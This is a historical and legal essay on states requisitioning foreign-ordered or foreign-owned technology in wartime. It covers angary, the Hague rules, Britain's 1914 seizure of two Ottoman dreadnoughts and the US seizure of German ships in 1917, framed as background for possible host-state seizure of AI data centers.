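# Wartime requisition of foreign-ordered and foreign-owned technology, from battleships to AI data centers

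## What wartime requisition is and how the cases will be compared

In wartime requisition, a state at war compels owners to hand over property, or the use of it, for public need, and normally must pay them. Governments have mostly requisitioned property from their own people, such as horses, houses, grain and trucks. But they have also taken things that foreigners had ordered, owned or operated on their soil, including some of the most advanced machines of the day. In August 1914 Britain took two battleships that its shipyards were finishing for the Ottoman Empire. In 1917 the United States took the German liners that had been in its harbors since the First World War began. Since 2022 Russian airlines have kept flying jets whose foreign owners asked for them back.

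Governments could also requisition AI data centers, the buildings full of specialized chips where companies train and run artificial intelligence. American firms now place some of this computing abroad, including in Gulf states close to the 2026 war with Iran. Much of the evidence about what a host state (the state where the asset is located) would do with it in wartime comes from earlier cases involving other technology.

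### Requisition and its neighbors

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines requisition as a belligerent state's mandatory demand for the temporary or permanent use of property or services, in return for compensation. A belligerent is a state that is a party to the war, and any other state is a neutral. The definition covers both taking a ship for the length of a war and keeping it permanently.

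Confiscation is a taking without payment, and belligerents historically applied it to enemy property. Requisition carries a duty to pay, so a taking is still a requisition if the government owes compensation but delays it for twenty years.

When a government only stops an export, the owner keeps title to the goods, and often possession, but cannot move them out of the country. The government gains time and keeps the goods from anyone else, but it does not get the use of them. An export stop can also work together with requisition, as it did in the Privy Council's *The Zamora* (1916), a British case about a Swedish company's copper. The Attorney-General argued that requisition did the company no hardship because, even if it won its copper back, wartime export controls would stop it from shipping the copper without a licence.

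A government can also take control of a company without taking ownership of it. The shares and machines stay in the owner's name, while officials replace the managers or gain a veto over their decisions. The Dutch government's 2025 intervention at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, is an example. This method suits an operating business, whose value lies in its staff and contracts as much as in its equipment.

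### Enemy ships and occupied territory: the 1907 Hague rules

Before 1907, international law did not stop a belligerent from confiscating enemy merchant ships that were in its harbors when war broke out. From the Crimean War onward, some countries had given such ships a reasonable time to leave, but the law did not require this practice. The *Hague Convention (VI) on Enemy Merchant Ships* (1907) made part of it law. Article 1 only calls it "desirable" that the ships be allowed to depart freely, but Article 2 forbids the belligerent to confiscate a ship that could not leave in time or was not allowed to leave. The belligerent may either hold the ship without compensation and return it after the war, or requisition it and pay compensation.

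The convention had two large gaps. Article 5 excludes merchant ships whose build shows an intention to convert them into warships, which could matter a good deal for a fast liner. Under Article 6, the convention applies only if every belligerent in the war is a party to it. The Dutch government's treaty record, *Convention relative to the legal position of enemy merchant ships* (1907), lists Bulgaria as signing in October 1907 but gives no date of ratification. Bulgaria entered the First World War in 1915, and under a literal reading of Article 6, one belligerent that wasn't a party was enough to make the convention inapplicable to all the others.

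Article 53 of the regulations annexed to *Hague Convention IV* (1907), another treaty from the same conference, looks closer to computing, but it binds an army of occupation, not a host state acting on its own soil. It allows the army to seize all appliances "adapted for the transmission of news", even from private owners, provided that it restores them and settles compensation when peace comes. The drafters had telegraphs in mind, and the phrase may not cover AI chips, whose main work is calculation. Article 42 defines occupied territory as territory under the authority of a hostile army. Schmitt (2013), in *Occupation*, a chapter of the *Tallinn Manual* on cyber warfare, reports that the manual's experts agreed that occupation occurs when the occupying power substitutes its own authority for that of a government no longer able to perform public functions. A host state is the government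 that an occupier would displace. An invader that overran a foreign company's data center would therefore have to consider Article 53, including the duty to return the equipment, but any limits on the host have to come from other rules.

### Angary

One such source for neutral property is angary, a belligerent's right under international law to take neutral property within its territory when necessary, provided it pays compensation. In the medieval form, which Louis XIV later used heavily, a ruler short of transport seized neutral merchant ships in his harbors and forced their crews to carry his troops and supplies. States began renouncing the practice by treaty in the seventeenth century. The modern right covers only property, so a belligerent that uses it to take a neutral's machine gains no claim on the people who know how to run it.

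A leading British statement of the modern right to requisition came out of a dispute over about 400 tons of copper. In April 1915 a British cruiser stopped the Zamora, a Swedish steamship carrying the copper from New York to Stockholm, and the authorities brought her to Barrow-in-Furness. Her case went to a prize court, which decides whether a captor may keep a ship or cargo taken in war. Before the court had ruled, the War Department asked for the copper, and the judge handed it over. A Swedish company appealed to the Privy Council, which heard appeals in prize cases.

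The Privy Council found that jurists generally agreed angary carries a duty of full compensation, but disagreed widely about how pressing the need must be. Some required a necessity that touched the state's survival, while others thought public utility was enough. The judges tested both views against the Franco-German war of 1870, when the German army sank British ships in the Seine and used Austrian railway cars to move troops and munitions. Bismarck pleaded pressing danger, and his government offered full payment. The judges plainly did not believe that Germany's existence had been at stake, but Britain and Austria had acquiesced. State practice therefore supported the looser standard, under which a very high degree of convenience is enough.

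The Privy Council then set its own three limits on requisitioning property in a prize court's custody. The state must need the property urgently for defense, the war or other national security purposes. There must be a real question whether the property is lawful prize, since otherwise it should go back to its owner. And the court, not the government, must decide whether the right applies. On urgency, however, judges should as a rule treat a responsible officer's sworn statement as conclusive, so a government can easily meet that test by submitting a properly worded affidavit. The War Department's affidavit fell short because it stated only that the department desired to requisition the copper.

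A court that rules after a requisition can often award little besides money. When the Crown lost in April 1916, the War Department had long since received the copper and had either used it up or mixed it so that it could no longer be identified. The judges would not make the government supply other copper in its place, but they gave the company leave to claim damages if it eventually won the main case.

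The other condition of angary, presence in the territory, is complicated by how the property came to be there. The Privy Council thought it plausible that an owner who puts property in a country submits it to that country's law, at least for some purposes, and it contrasted the goods of a foreigner who carries on business in Britain with a ship that merely calls at a British port. Nobody had consented to the Zamora's presence. The judges held that international usage had developed its own rule on requisitioning neutral goods, and that a belligerent could not simply apply its domestic law to them. A data center is the opposite case from the Zamora, because its owner chose the site, probably signed contracts under local law, and means to stay for years. A host would therefore probably use its domestic powers first and invoke angary, if at all, in reply to a foreign government's protest.

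The right soon became part of English domestic law as well. During the war the British government had requisitioned an Egyptian company's timber, which had reached Britain without the company's consent. The Court of Appeal decided the case on 15 July 1924, according to the case report *Commercial and Estates Company of Egypt v. Board of Trade* (1933), though lawyers usually cite it by the date of its 1925 law report. *The Right of Angary* (1927), an article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, summarizes the decision as holding that the Crown has a prerogative right, meaning a power that does not depend on a statute, to requisition neutrals' goods found in the country when the defense of the realm requires it, on payment of compensation. Two judges, Bankes and Atkin, held this, while the third, Scrutton, dissented on another ground and found it unnecessary to rule on the prerogative.

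The words about payment mattered to foreign owners because the government's lawyers had argued in *The Zamora* that the Crown could take neutral property in Britain under the common law without compensation. The Egyptian company had only a limited right to dispute the amount, though. Lloyd's Law Reports' *The Commercial and Estates Company of Egypt v. Board of Trade* (1925) records a further appeal over a sum that the War Compensation Court had assessed under the Indemnity Act 1920, and claimants could appeal that court's decisions only on matters of law.

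Whether angary covers a data center depends on the definition used. The glossary of *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* (2021) confines it to "neutral merchant vessels, aircraft, and other means of transport", which would exclude servers. But in two cases British judges applied the right to copper and timber, which are not means of transport either. Their reasoning would extend more easily to servers and chips than to a data center's land and building, since neither case concerned real property.

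### Ordered, owned, operated

Technology located in one country can be foreign-ordered, foreign-owned or foreign-operated. The Ottoman battleships of 1914 were foreign-ordered because British yards were building them under contract and had not yet delivered them. The German liners in American ports were foreign-owned because they were finished ships that belonged to German companies. An asset is foreign-operated when a foreign company runs it from day to day, whoever owns the building or the machines. Under the plan announced in 2025 for Stargate UAE, a computing complex in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 would build the complex and two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, would operate it. Russia's leased airliners were foreign-owned, but local crews and mechanics flew and maintained them. Whether an asset's operators are foreign or local directly affects how soon a state can use it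 after taking it.

An AI data center needs land, a building and a very large supply of electricity. The building houses racks of servers that hold the AI chips, along with cooling equipment, data storage and a fast internal network that lets thousands of chips work on one job. Fiber-optic lines connect the site to outside networks. Compute is the industry's term for the processing capacity of those chips when they are powered, cooled, networked and running, so an uninstalled chip provides none. The AI models that run on this equipment are made up of numbers called weights, which are stored as files. Anyone with a usable copy of a model's weights can run it on suitable machines elsewhere.

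Each of these layers can have a different owner. A local developer or a state fund may hold the land and the building and lease them to a cloud company. The cloud company may own the chips or rent them from a finance company. An AI developer may own nothing on the site except the models it loads onto rented machines, which may also hold its customers' data. An order to requisition "the data center" could therefore affect a landlord from the host country, a foreign lender and an American AI company at once. A host country that wanted computing power would need the chips, the electricity and the building in working order together. If it wanted a particular model, it would need the model's weights, and seizing the building might not give it a readable copy.

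### The four questions

Battleships and data centers have little in common as machines, but the same four questions apply to the taking of either.

1. What was the owner to the host at the moment of taking: an ally, a neutral, a likely enemy or an enemy? The answer affects which rules apply, and also how much the host stands to lose by giving offense.
2. What legal power did the host use? It might be a statute, the prerogative, angary or a clause in the contract, and sometimes a government acts first and finds its authority later.
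3. How soon did the asset work for its new holder? Taking possession can be the work of an afternoon, while getting the thing to run may require crews, spare parts or repairs.
4. What did the host pay or suffer afterwards? Compensation belongs here, and so do lawsuits, retaliation and the loss of later business.

The Zamora's copper belonged to a neutral owner. The government relied on a rule of prize procedure, but the Privy Council decided that the rule could not oblige a judge to hand the cargo over. The War Department could use the copper as soon as it arrived, and the Crown was left exposed to a claim for damages. It is much harder to say whether a government can use more advanced equipment, which may need a crew or software and which someone in another country may be able to switch off.

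## Britain takes two Ottoman battleships, 1914

In July 1914 British shipyards were finishing two battleships for the Ottoman Empire, Reşadiye at Vickers in Barrow-in-Furness and Sultan Osman at Armstrong on the Tyne. Both were dreadnoughts, the big-gun type that Britain had introduced in 1906 and that navies then used as a measure of their strength. Britain took both ships at the start of August, before it entered the First World War. Many Turks have believed ever since that the loss pushed their country into the war on Germany's side, and much of the writing about the case is about whether it did.

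### The orders

The Ottomans wanted the ships mainly for use against Greece. In the First Balkan War of 1912–13, a modern Greek cruiser, the Averof, had outperformed the old Ottoman battleships, and Greece had captured Aegean islands that the Ottoman government meant to get back. The contract for Reşadiye, which was to carry ten 13.5-inch guns, dates from 28 July 1911. Conlin (2021), whose study *‘Our Dear Reşadiye’* draws on the archives of Vickers and several banks, notes that Vickers supplied everything from the hull and turrets to the officers' sword belts. Vickers launched the hull on 3 September 1913, still without guns or superstructure.

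Brazil ordered the Sultan Osman from Armstrong in 1911 as the Rio de Janeiro, with fourteen 12-inch guns, but by 1913 wanted to sell her. Miller's *Superior Force* describes the sale. The Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy, declared her "unsuitable for the British Navy". Rear-Admiral Arthur Limpus, a British officer who headed a naval mission in Ottoman service, suggested that Britain buy her anyway to take her off the market, but the Admiralty refused. In November 1913 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, supported a Greek purchase with French money. The Ottomans bought her first, with a loan from a Paris bank, and the British minister in Brazil confirmed the sale in mid-December. The Admiralty sent sailors to take the ship less than a year after judging her unsuitable.

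The Ottoman navy had one of the best relationships with British industry of any customer. In December 1913 Armstrong and Vickers won the contract to reorganize the empire's dockyards and build a new naval base. In April 1914 they signed what Conlin calls the largest Ottoman defense contract up to then, worth almost £4 million, for a third dreadnought called Fatih, two scout cruisers, four destroyers, two submarines and a floating dock.

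In April 1914 the Navy Minister, Cemal, asked for stronger assurances that the British government could not seize the newly ordered ships. Vincent Caillard, the finance director of Vickers, reported the demand on 22 April. Conlin finds the reason for it unclear, but two days later the Western powers recognized Greek sovereignty over the disputed islands, and Cemal may have feared that Britain would hold back ships that everyone expected him to use there. The Ottomans therefore recognized the risk of seizure three months before the war but kept buying ships.

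### The last week of peace

Churchill already had an Admiralty plan, in place since 1912, to speed up work on every warship in British yards, including those for foreign customers, that the builders could finish within six months of a war's outbreak. *The Impact of the Confiscation of the Turkish Dreadnoughts* (Richter, 2013) quotes his memoirs on the plan.

The British admiral Limpus took the Ottoman fleet to sea on 22 July to meet Sultan Osman and bring her home, according to his own report, cited from his papers in Dal (2022), *Osmanlı İmparatorluğu'nun Birinci Dünya Savaşı'na Girişi ve İngiliz Bahriye Misyonu*. Some 500 Ottoman sailors, whom Limpus had trained for months, reached the Tyne by steamer on 27 July to collect her. The next day Churchill had the Admiralty count both Ottoman dreadnoughts in British strength and asked about the legal and financial consequences of taking them.

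Richter gives the fullest account of the days that followed. On 29 July Eyre Crowe, a senior Foreign Office official, warned the Admiralty that Sultan Osman was taking on coal and would soon sail. Churchill told his admirals that the builders should delay her by every means. On 30 July Crowe advised the Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, to let the Admiralty do what it thought best and defend the action diplomatically afterwards, and Grey agreed. The Admiralty meanwhile told Armstrong's yard to let no one hoist the Ottoman flag on the ship. Churchill doubted that shipyard workers could hold off several hundred sailors, so on 31 July he ordered the navy to occupy her. The Cabinet agreed that day to bring both ships into the Royal Navy, and British sailors boarded Sultan Osman on 1 August.

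The flag mattered because a commissioned warship flying its own state's flag is immune from the host country's jurisdiction, and sending an armed party aboard comes close to an act of war. An unfinished ship still held by its builder has no such protection. When the Ottoman ambassador protested, a Foreign Office official told him the ships had been detained only temporarily and admitted there might have been complications if they had already flown the Ottoman flag.

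Other accounts date the boarding differently. Conlin writes that British sailors boarded Reşadiye on 31 July and that the Admiralty requisitioned Sultan Osman on 3 August. Dal puts the boarding of Sultan Osman on 30 July. But Dal and Richter both rely here on Martin Gilbert's biography of Churchill, and Richter's later date is more plausible because the Admiralty was still depending on the shipyard on 30 July. Conlin says Churchill had Reşadiye boarded to keep Ottoman sailors from raising their flag, but this reason fits Sultan Osman better, because the Ottoman crew was waiting on the Tyne and Reşadiye was on the opposite coast. Most probably, Churchill's order of 31 July led the navy to secure both ships, with sailors aboard Sultan Osman by 1 August, and the formal requisition followed on 3 August. The news had reached Constantinople by the evening of 1 August, when Enver, the War Minister,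 had a telegram about it.

Neither ship was about to leave for home when Britain seized it, although Ottoman newspapers wrote that the British had acted half an hour before departure. Sultan Osman was due to sail on 16 August, and in February Vickers had told the bank financing Reşadiye to expect delivery around mid-October.

### On what authority

Britain was still at peace when its navy occupied Sultan Osman on 1 August and when the requisition followed on 3 August. Miller recounts that the Cabinet refused Churchill's demand for immediate mobilization on the morning of 1 August, and Britain declared war on Germany only late on 4 August. Angary therefore cannot justify the boarding or the requisition, because only a belligerent may use it.

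When Churchill asked for advice, the Foreign Office reportedly replied that there was no precedent for such a seizure in peacetime, and that in wartime it would be lawful but of doubtful wisdom, though Richter's account of this reply is second-hand. Richter concludes that the occupation was a clear breach of international law and endorses the historian Barbara Tuchman's phrase for it, "a piece of piracy". Conlin is impatient with such language and thinks the legal question would need its own essay.

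British domestic law provided stronger grounds for taking the ships, though little of it was settled in 1914. A royal proclamation of 3 August authorized the Admiralty to requisition ships in home waters, but it covered only British ships, and a battleship on order for a foreign government does not obviously qualify. The broader argument relies on the Crown's prerogative power to requisition. The Court of Appeal accepted that power in the Egyptian timber case, but its ruling came ten years later and concerned property taken in wartime. A government lawyer in 1914 could have plausibly argued for the power, but had no judgment to cite that covered a friendly state's battleship in the last days of peace.

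The contracts do not seem to have given Britain the legal power to take the ships either. On 3 August the Foreign Office asked the Ottoman government to transfer its contract so that Britain could complete the ship for the Royal Navy, and offered to reimburse what the Ottomans had paid. If the builders' contracts had already let Britain step in during an emergency, it would have had little reason to ask. With Ottoman consent, the transfer would have been an ordinary purchase, and Britain would not have needed a legal power to requisition. The Ottomans did not consent at the time, so Britain's basis for keeping the ships was that it already had possession of them.

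### Who had paid for them

Most histories repeat the story that ordinary Ottomans had bought the ships with their own savings, a story that made the seizure especially bitter. The Ottoman Navy League, a patriotic association founded in 1909, collected money at rallies, auctions and theatrical performances and gave medals to its donors. After the seizure one newspaper wrote that the money had come out of families' food and children's mouths. Richter tells the story much as the League did, describing donation boxes in coffee houses and schools. In his message of regret to Enver, Churchill mentioned the patriotism with which people all over Turkey had raised the money.

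Conlin found in bank and company records that lenders had paid for the ships. Vickers' price for Reşadiye was £1,795,500. The Ottomans financed it with treasury bills, which are a government's promises to pay fixed sums on fixed dates, and investors bought these at a discount. Interest and other charges raised the total cost to £2,939,478. When Britain took the ship, the Ottomans had paid £1,060,675, or 36 percent of that total. Conlin calculates that they had paid 59 percent of Vickers' price, which excludes the financing.

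The National Bank of Turkey, which Ottoman ministers had helped set up to gain access to European capital, arranged the loan in 1911 but had trouble finding buyers for the bills. By mid-July it had placed £924,000 worth, of which its own leading shareholders took £400,000, probably much more than they wanted. Vickers agreed to accept up to £320,000 of its payment in bills, in effect lending its customer part of the price.

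Sultan Osman's financing was worse. The Paris bank Périer Frères issued 100 million francs of treasury bills, about £4 million, and the Ottoman interior minister later claimed that the government was paying 20 percent interest. Sources disagree on the ship's price. A report from Brazil in December 1913 gave £1.25 million down and £940,000 in instalments, while Richter gives £2.75 million. In March 1914 the British ambassador put the amount still owed at £780,000 for Sultan Osman and £950,000 for Reşadiye.

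The League could not have raised that much money. In May 1910, its best month before the war, it took in 32,822 Ottoman lira. At that rate it would have needed more than five years to cover the basic price of Reşadiye alone. Over its whole life, to 1919, it collected about 3.5 million lira, compared with more than 9 million for the naval program of 1910–14. In December 1913 a law made civil servants give up a month's salary to help pay for Sultan Osman. Even if all of that money had reached the League, which Conlin doubts, it would have covered only about a fifth of the ship's price. Conlin concludes that the League probably contributed nothing to the big ships. Its surviving records are too thin for a full audit to confirm this, but the loan papers strongly support his judgment.

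Ottoman ministers knew all this, since they had negotiated the loans. But they had let the public believe otherwise, and that belief limited what they could do. When the National Bank suggested in July 1913 that the government sell Reşadiye to ease its debts, Cavid, a former finance minister, replied that no Ottoman cabinet could do so, and cited the League. A year later the same constraint made it harder to settle with Britain.

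### The compensation that never came

On 1 August, when British sailors were already aboard the ship on the Tyne, the Ottomans paid Vickers a £700,000 instalment on Fatih and the other vessels ordered in April. Vickers returned the money through the Imperial Ottoman Bank six days later. The refund covered only these vessels, which Britain had not taken, and left the account for the two seized battleships unsettled.

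Britain offered compensation for the ships and a guarantee of Ottoman sovereignty against Greek attack. The Ottoman ambassador in London urged his government to accept. Said Halim, the Grand Vizier and head of government, answered on 17 August that a national subscription had paid for the ships and that no government could sell them while "discontent reigns across the Empire". Grey repeated the offer the next day.

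Churchill meanwhile offered Enver terms of his own. Britain would return both ships in full repair at the end of the war and pay £1,000 a day for them until then, in weekly transfers. That came to £365,000 a year, about a tenth of the ships' combined price of £3.68 million that Richter cites. In return, the Ottomans had to stay neutral and send home the German crews of the Goeben and the Breslau, two warships that had just arrived at Constantinople. Richter writes that Enver refused even to accept the message, because it reminded him of haggling in a bazaar. Yet the Churchill Archives Centre catalogues a telegram of 18 August in which the British ambassador, Louis Mallet, reported that Enver had reacted favorably. The two reports may both be true, since Enver was by then party to a secret alliance with Germany and had good reason to be pleasant to Mallet. The German crews stayed, and the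 payments never came due.

On 9 September the Ottomans changed their minds, and Said Halim announced that he wanted to sell both ships, to the intense relief of the British ambassador. Had he said so in August, Britain would have had the ships by consent. Now the Admiralty objected that the Ottomans had broken their neutrality by letting the German warships in and failing to intern the crews, and that paying them a lump sum during the war would be against the public interest. This was reasonable from London's side, because money paid in September might have bought shells for use against British troops in November. It also meant that Britain's promise of compensation, which had helped to make the seizure look respectable, lapsed as soon as the Ottomans tried to collect.

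The lenders lost next, when the Ottomans did not pay £113,780 of the Reşadiye bills that fell due on 14 September. The Ottomans also threatened to stop paying for the ships ordered in April unless Grey guaranteed that Britain would not seize those too. Cemal had wanted this assurance in the spring. Grey gave it only in late October, about a week before the two countries were at war, which greatly embarrassed Caillard.

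British industry also lost its position in the Ottoman dockyards. Cemal warned in August that he would cancel the agreement with Armstrong and Vickers if the British naval mission left, and that the empire would order no more ships from Britain. On 15 August the Navy Ministry removed Limpus from his command and barred his officers from its ships. On 24 November, with the countries at war, the Ottoman government dissolved the dockyard company.

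After 1918, Vickers, the National Bank and various diplomats spent more than a decade working out what each owed the others. The British and Turkish governments settled their side sooner, in Article 58 of the Treaty of Lausanne, the 1923 peace between Turkey and the Allies. Turkey agreed not to reclaim the money it had paid for the warships Britain requisitioned in 1914, and gave up all claims in the matter. Britain had promised to pay for the ships when it requisitioned them, but under the treaty it paid nothing for them. Turkey later ordered more warships from British yards, and Britain took over some of those too when war came in 1939.

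### Did the seizure bring the Ottomans into the war?

Richter argues that the seizure brought the Ottoman Empire into the war, or was at least one of the main reasons it entered. In his view, the loss of the ships shifted the Ottoman government away from the neutralists and towards Enver, influenced the German alliance, and opened the way for the Goeben and the Breslau, whose gunfire then started the war with Russia. Celâl Bayar, a later president of Turkey, also counted the seizure of Reşadiye among the main reasons for Ottoman entry.

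The alliance is the weakest part of this case. Miller's chronology shows that the Ottomans sought it before Britain took the ships. As late as 18 July, the German ambassador in Constantinople, Hans von Wangenheim, thought the empire worthless as an ally, but on 24 July the Kaiser ordered him to negotiate. On 28 July Wangenheim reported that the Grand Vizier wanted a secret alliance against Russia, and Berlin accepted the same day. Churchill was only then asking his officials what would happen if Britain took the ships. The two governments signed the alliance at 4 p.m. on 2 August.

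Enver had his telegram about the two dreadnoughts by the evening of 1 August, when leading members of the government met Wangenheim at the Grand Vizier's villa. It may have helped him persuade hesitant colleagues. But he was pressing for a treaty whose terms the two sides had been discussing for days, and he falsely told the meeting that the Grand Vizier had already signed it. The news could have hastened the signing, but it cannot explain why the Ottomans had asked for an alliance. Brandon, in *Imperial Concerns at the Heart of the British-Ottoman Rupture, 1914*, points to other motives: the Ottoman leaders had made overtures to Britain's side without success, and they saw involvement in the war as necessary.

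The seizure more plausibly shaped the Goeben affair. The Goeben was a German battlecruiser, as heavily armed as a battleship but faster. It and the light cruiser Breslau made up Germany's Mediterranean squadron. On 1 August Wangenheim asked for the Goeben to strengthen the Ottoman fleet against Russia, but the Kaiser refused. Germany reversed that decision after the alliance was signed, and early on 4 August the squadron's commander, Admiral Souchon, received orders to sail to Constantinople. On 6 August the Ottoman cabinet agreed to open the Dardanelles to him in return for German promises that included help in recovering the islands. The ships arrived on 10 August, with the British navy hunting them.

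As a neutral, the Ottoman Empire should have sent the German ships away, or disarmed them and interned their crews. Instead it announced on 11 August that it had bought both, and renamed them Yavuz Sultan Selim and Midilli. The German crews stayed aboard. Brandon calls the purchase fictitious and sees it as partly retaliation for the British seizure. The Ottoman government said publicly that it had to match Greece at sea after Britain had taken its dreadnoughts. The seizure had given the Ottomans a respectable reason to keep two German warships, and Britain could hardly object to the purchase without drawing attention to its own conduct.

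Richter goes further and maintains that without the seizure the German ships would never have sought shelter in Constantinople, which is harder to accept. Once Britain was in the war, Souchon could fight and lose, confine his ships to an Austrian port, or try to reach Constantinople, where Germany now had an ally. He would have had a strong reason to go there even if Sultan Osman had been on its way home. Richter is more persuasive about who would have commanded the fleet afterwards. With two new dreadnoughts under Ottoman officers, the navy would have depended less on Souchon, and Enver could not have counted on those officers to attack Russia as the German commanders did in late October. Russia declared war on 2 November, and Britain followed on 5 November.

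Those three months of delay are also evidence against the idea that the Ottomans were rushed into war. During that time they obtained a new loan from a reluctant Deutsche Bank, and their head of government tried to sell Britain the same ships whose loss had supposedly made peace impossible. Conlin accepts that the seizure contributed to the Ottoman entry into the war, but thinks that giving it more weight would excuse the men who chose to fight.

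The seizure did make the Ottoman leaders' choice easier to justify at home. British consuls across the empire reported that agitators were using it to turn opinion against Britain. Limpus wrote to Mallet in September that British naval influence had been growing until the seizure, which had either caused a violent reaction against the British or given the Germans the means to stir one up. The story that public donations had paid for the ships made the reaction worse than the facts warranted, but neither government had reason to correct it. Ottoman ministers would have had to admit to the loans, and a British statement that the ships were mostly bought on credit would not have calmed anyone.

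Britain knew little of this when it acted. On 31 July the Cabinet regarded the Ottoman Empire as a neutral with which relations had recently improved. The empire secretly allied itself with Germany on 2 August, the day before the formal requisition, but Brandon dates British knowledge of the treaty to late October. Churchill later defended himself by arguing that if he had let the two dreadnoughts go, they would have joined the Goeben and tied down at least four British ships. Richter objects that Churchill could not have known in July that the Goeben would turn up at Constantinople. At the time, he could have argued more simply that Britain had only seven more dreadnoughts than Germany and could add two by taking the Ottoman ships.

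### HMS Erin and HMS Agincourt

The Royal Navy could use both ships within weeks. It commissioned Sultan Osman as HMS Agincourt on 7 August and completed her on 20 August. Reşadiye, renamed HMS Erin, was also complete by the end of the month, well ahead of the October date that Vickers had given in February. No foreign power could have put the ships into service so fast, because the British builders still had their workforce on the spot and British sailors knew the types of guns and machinery. The main shortage was crew. The Admiralty had not planned to man Agincourt, which needed more than a thousand men, so it drew some from the royal yachts and others from naval detention barracks.

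Both ships spent the war in the North Sea and took part in the Battle of Jutland in 1916. Agincourt fired her main guns there, and Erin was the only British dreadnought in the battle that did not. By then Britain comfortably outnumbered the German battle fleet. The extra ships had been worth more in the autumn of 1914, when the margin was thin and a German mine sank the dreadnought Audacious. After the war, Britain tried and failed to sell Agincourt back to Brazil. It sold both ships for scrap in December 1922, seven months before Turkey signed away its claim to them.

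### The other foreign warships

Britain also requisitioned warships from other countries, though the term covers some very different transactions. Conlin names Brazil, Chile, Norway and Greece among the states affected, with Greece losing four destroyers.

Britain treated Chile the most carefully, because it needed Chilean nitrate for explosives. The Chilean battleship Almirante Latorre was under construction at Armstrong's. *Keeping the Germans Out of the Straits* (Seligmann 2016) shows that, contrary to one recent history, Chile had not sold her to the Ottomans by January 1914, and that the Ottomans had only two dreadnoughts on order at that point. Britain bought her from Chile by agreement in September 1914 and renamed her HMS Canada. Britain also took over four large Chilean destroyers, one of which the Germans sank at Jutland. In 1920 Chile bought back the battleship and the three surviving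 destroyers. It did not recover a second battleship, Almirante Cochrane, which Britain bought in 1918 and finished as the aircraft carrier HMS Eagle.

Brazil had three river monitors, shallow-draft gunboats for the Amazon, waiting at Vickers' yard. It could not pay for them, and Vickers was already looking for another buyer when the Admiralty bought them in August 1914, so Brazil had little cause for complaint. In July 1915 two of them, as HMS Severn and HMS Mersey, destroyed the German cruiser Königsberg in an East African river delta that larger warships could not enter.

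The four Greek destroyers joined the Royal Navy in 1914, and early in 1915 Britain bought two light cruisers that a yard on the Mersey was building for Greece. Britain kept all six ships. The Admiralty had once tried to steer the Rio de Janeiro away from other buyers for Greece's sake. Greece stayed neutral until 1917 and then joined Britain's side.

Norway had ordered two coastal defense ships from Armstrong at about £370,000 each and had paid roughly two-thirds of the price. Britain refunded the money and took the ships. It had to alter them, partly so that their guns could fire standard British ammunition, and did not complete them until 1918. One, HMS Glatton, caught fire in Dover harbor within weeks of entering service, and the navy torpedoed her to keep her magazines from exploding beside the town. Britain offered the other to Norway after the war, but the alterations had made her too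 wide for the Norwegian dock she was meant to use, and Norway declined.

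## The United States takes the German ships in its ports, 1917

When the United States declared war on Germany on 6 April 1917, about ninety German merchant ships were in American harbors, from Boston to the Philippines. Many had been there since August 1914. Customs officers seized them that morning, but most of the crews had already wrecked the ships' engines. Unlike the Ottoman battleships, which British shipyard workers held until the navy stepped in, the German ships were finished and had their own engineers living aboard. Those engineers had had more than two years to consider what to do if the Americans tried to take the ships.

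### Why the ships stayed

The largest of the German ships was Vaterland, a passenger liner of the Hamburg-American Line. *History of the U.S.S. Leviathan*, compiled by a committee of her later American crew, describes her at her pier in Hoboken, New Jersey, on 1 August 1914, with some 3,600 passengers booked to sail that day. The German ships in port had orders to stay there. Angry ticket holders stormed the piers, and a few days later thousands of German reservists demanded that their consul send them home on Vaterland. The British navy was soon patrolling outside the three-mile limit of American waters, and would probably have captured or sunk any German liner that crossed it.

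American officials distinguished between two kinds of German ship. A few were warships or armed raiders, which the United States had interned and had to hold until the war ended. The navy called the merchant ships refugee ships. They had come in by choice and could leave at any time if their captains were willing to face the British. A navy staff paper of 8 April 1917, enclosed with the letter *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson* (1917), makes this distinction and counts 102 merchant ships.

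The war was using up the world's shipping, so the idle German ships were tempting. But the United States had no good way to take them while it was neutral, because the right of angary belongs to belligerents. Buying them was also awkward. When Wilson's government proposed a state-owned merchant fleet in 1914, Britain and France objected that it might buy German ships, and opponents in the Senate blocked the bill in early 1915.

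A neutral country that seized German ships risked war, as Portugal's case showed. In February 1916, at Britain's request, the Portuguese government seized around seventy German ships sheltering in its ports. Portugal was short of shipping and promised to settle compensation later. Because it was not yet in the war, it had to rely on its own law rather than a belligerent's rights. Germany protested, and declared war on 9 March. The two countries had other disputes, and their troops had already fought in Africa. Several leading Portuguese politicians also wanted to join the Allies, and may have found a German declaration of war acceptable or even welcome. Wilson, who won re-election that November as the president who had kept the United States out of the war, did not want Germany to declare war on his country.

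Daniels's staff traced the German policy of disabling refugee ships to the vessels in Portuguese ports. By 1917 the German captains in America had known for a year, since the Portuguese seizure, that a host country might take their ships. The German government had evidently decided that no host should get them in working order.

### The last weeks of neutrality

The Americans knew about some of the damage well before they entered the war. *Liner Crippled in America* (1917), in New Zealand's Taihape Daily Times, reported a court case over one crippled liner in the winter of 1917. A witness told the judge that repairs to her high-pressure cylinders and engine would take at least six months. The court gave her owners until 20 February to post a $200,000 bond for prompt repairs, or a marshal would sell her on 11 April.

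The crew of the freighter Liebenfels went further and sank its own ship in the harbor at Charleston, South Carolina, on 31 January. According to the National Park Service's *Sabotage and Naval Preparedness in Charleston*, the crew acted on orders from the German government, probably through its consul in Atlanta. American courts later convicted the captain and eight of his officers.

On 27 March, ten days before the declaration of war, Wilson considered removing German sailors from their ships to prevent sabotage, but decided against it. The next afternoon the commandant of the Philadelphia Navy Yard telephoned the head of the navy about two interned raiders, Kronprinz Wilhelm and Prinz Eitel Friedrich. The record of the call, *Captain Robert L. Russell, Commandant, Philadelphia Navy Yard, to Admiral William S. Benson* (1917), reports that someone had recently disabled the engines of both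 ships. Searchers had also found flammable material spread around the vessels, close to cans of kerosene, which convinced Russell that the crews were ready to burn the ships. A fire could have also destroyed part of the navy yard. Benson told him to put guards aboard at once and muster every man on the upper deck.

### From possession to title

American officials met the German captains aboard Vaterland the night before the seizure and told them they would tolerate no violence. Officers came for the ship at about four in the morning and met no resistance. The U.S.S. Leviathan History Committee dates this to 5 April in one place and to 6 April in another. The later date is more likely because the United States declared war that day. The Germans went to the immigration station at Ellis Island and then to a camp in Georgia.

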